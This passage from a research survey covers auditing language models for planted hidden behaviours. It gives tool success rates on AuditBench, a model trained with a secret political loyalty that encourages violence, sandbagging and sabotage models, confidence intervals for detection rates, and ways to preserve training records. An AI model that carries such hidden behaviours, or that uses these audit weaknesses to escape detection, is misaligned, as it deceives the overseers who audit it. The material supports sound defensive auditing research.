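| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's answer, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
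| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. They work by having a second model write many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself. When the agent had the text-completion tool without a second model to help, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Some tools made the results worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults.

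Interpretability tools helped with some models. One set of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. When tested on one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 when it could see which internal features were active, and 15 of 16 with prompts from a helper model.

How the implant was trained into the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

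Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied what the searcher knew. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence and other extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations. When the searcher didn't know the politician's name, none of five prompting techniques exposed the loyalty in 30 answers each, even if the searcher knew what kind of user triggered it. When the searcher knew the name, the best technique exposed it in 5 of 30 answers from one model.

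Five in 30 is a rate per answer, so it understates the chance of catching the model. If each answer has a one in six chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent answers will almost certainly expose it at least once. A single such answer is good evidence only if clean models don't produce it, and in these tests the untrained models never did. But when an automated agent knew both the name and the kind of user, the smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations, which would have looked like a success if its untrained version hadn't given them in 70%.

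### What a count can establish

Suppose that an audit finds 12 of 20 planted implants. The best estimate of its detection rate is 60%, but 20 is a small sample. An exact 95% interval runs from the lowest rate at which 12 or more successes would still be reasonably likely to the highest at which 12 or fewer would be. Its ends, *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>U</sub>, satisfy

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{20-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{20}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{20-k}=0.025 ,$$

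which gives 36% and 81%. The audit might miss almost two thirds of such implants, or only a fifth. Anthropic's 7 of 10 behaviours gives an interval of 35% to 93%. Finding one of two sandbaggers gives 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues rightly say that their games are too small to estimate a detection rate.

The interval also limits how reassuring a clean result can be. If an audit never flags clean models and catches 60% of implants, a pass reduces the odds that a model has an implant to 40% of their previous value. At the ends of the interval, that figure is 64% or 19%.

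An auditor who wants to claim a detection rate of at least 90% needs many more implants. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all *n* would be 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. Every miss raises the number of implants needed. The last column shows how often an audit with a true detection rate of 95% would pass.

| Implants planted | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
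|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% |

Even a very good audit would usually fail the smallest of these tests. To give such an audit about an 80% chance of passing, the organisers would have to plant about 180 implants and allow up to 11 misses.

These calculations assume that the implants are independent. Four models with the same planted behaviour are not, because a searcher who recognises it in one will probably recognise it in the others. If there are *n* models in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the sample is worth about

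$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. AuditBench has 56 models in groups of four. With a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, they count as about 22. The 896 runs with the best tool seem to fix its success rate to within 3 points, but as an estimate for new behaviours it could be off by about 20. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, since the agent used every tool on the same models.

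A count of implants found is also uninformative unless the auditor is tested on clean models too. A team that flags 12 of 20 implanted models and 12 of 20 clean ones does no better than chance at telling them apart. All the AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent's ten guesses about a clean model would include a plausible but false implant. The two blind games included too few clean models to settle this. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor flagged neither of two clean models, but an auditor with a 78% false positive rate would do the same about 5% of the time.

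The organisers can randomly decide which models get an implant, and give the clean ones a similar amount of harmless training. The searchers then can't work out which models have implants from the number of implanted models or from signs of fine-tuning.

### Why planted implants can mislead

A detection rate measured on planted implants applies to similar implants, and an attacker's may be harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much detection depends on the way an implant is made. They gave small language models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often.

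Interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. The most realistic method, which put altered examples into the data of an ordinary training stage, often produced quirks that were harder to find than those from separate fine-tuning. Teaching a second model to imitate the first one's answers usually made the quirk much harder to find. Most planted behaviours in auditing games come from separate fine-tuning, so their detection rates may overstate how often an audit would find an implant that entered through ordinary training data.

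Careless planting can also make an implant artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. Retraining the models by another method restored much of their ability to hold a conversation. A tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words also tended to become better at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most.

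The researchers then planted three biases in medical models, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 versions. The agent found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning were much easier to audit. An average success rate across all 163 would therefore depend heavily on how many models of each kind the researchers included.

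In AuditBench, the agent knew it was looking for a planted behaviour and had to keep investigating until it used up its allowance, whereas a real auditor may stop early because most models are probably clean. The agent might also find a fault that Llama 3.3 already had, which the scoring would count as a failure.

To save money, an auditor might plant several known implants in one model. But the implants can interfere with one another, as radioactive marks did when several owners marked parts of the same dataset, so the auditor could underestimate the detection rate for a single implant. On the other hand, finding one implant may show the searchers how to find the rest. Using a separate copy of the model for each implant avoids both problems and keeps the test implants out of the version people will use.

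### Registered keys, training records and reference checkpoints

Data suppliers and developers can make a later audit easier by preserving evidence before and during training. A supplier that marks its data can register the key, or a cryptographic hash of it, with a third party before releasing the data. The hash commits the supplier to the key without disclosing it. It should also cover a long random string, so nobody can recover a simple key by guessing. The supplier should register the test and its threshold at the same time.

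Registration proves that the supplier didn't choose the key to fit the model, which a dishonest supplier could easily do with word pairs. A supplier could still register many keys and reveal only the one with the lowest p-value, so the third party has to count the keys and the test has to correct for their number, just as an auditor corrects for trying many triggers. Having the third party draw the key would be better still, because the p-value is valid only if the key was drawn at random.

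A match shows that the model trained on the marked data or a copy of it, but it doesn't reveal an unregistered implant. If an attacker slips 250 poisoned documents into a marked dataset, the test for the mark gives much the same result as it would without them. Once somebody discovers the poison by other means, the supplier can use the mark to test which models trained on that dataset, though a model that doesn't match may still have trained on it.

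Training records document what the developer says went into the model and when. They can include a list of files, a hash of each one, the order of training and the settings. An auditor can use the hashes to check whether a file has changed since the developer recorded it, but not whether it was clean at the time. If a test finds a registered mark from a dataset that the records omit, the auditor has a reason to ask how the mark got into the model.

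Records are most useful when the auditor can also read the files. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of harm. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, 1 of 3 was. This worked better than questioning the finished models, but the samples contained several poisoned conversations. If 0.1% of the data were poisoned, as in Hu and colleagues' attack on agents, a sample of 100 would contain no poisoned examples about 90% of the time. Even reading all the data might not expose an implant like Bouaziz and colleagues' secret prompts, which never appear in it.

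Reference checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They help an auditor find when a behaviour appeared and so which data to examine first. The auditor can also directly compare the model before and after a stage. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one such comparison substantially improved on earlier methods for the AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. Another method did as well without the original model, by using a reference model with a safety prompt.

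The choice of reference model affects the number of false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues found that all five of their models, including the two benign ones, behaved worse than the Claude model then on public release. Comparing them with that model would have exposed every saboteur but also cast suspicion on the benign models. A checkpoint from just before the suspect training stage is a fairer reference, if it is itself clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data and the earliest saved checkpoint comes from after pretraining, both that checkpoint and the suspect model may contain the backdoor, and comparing them may reveal nothing.
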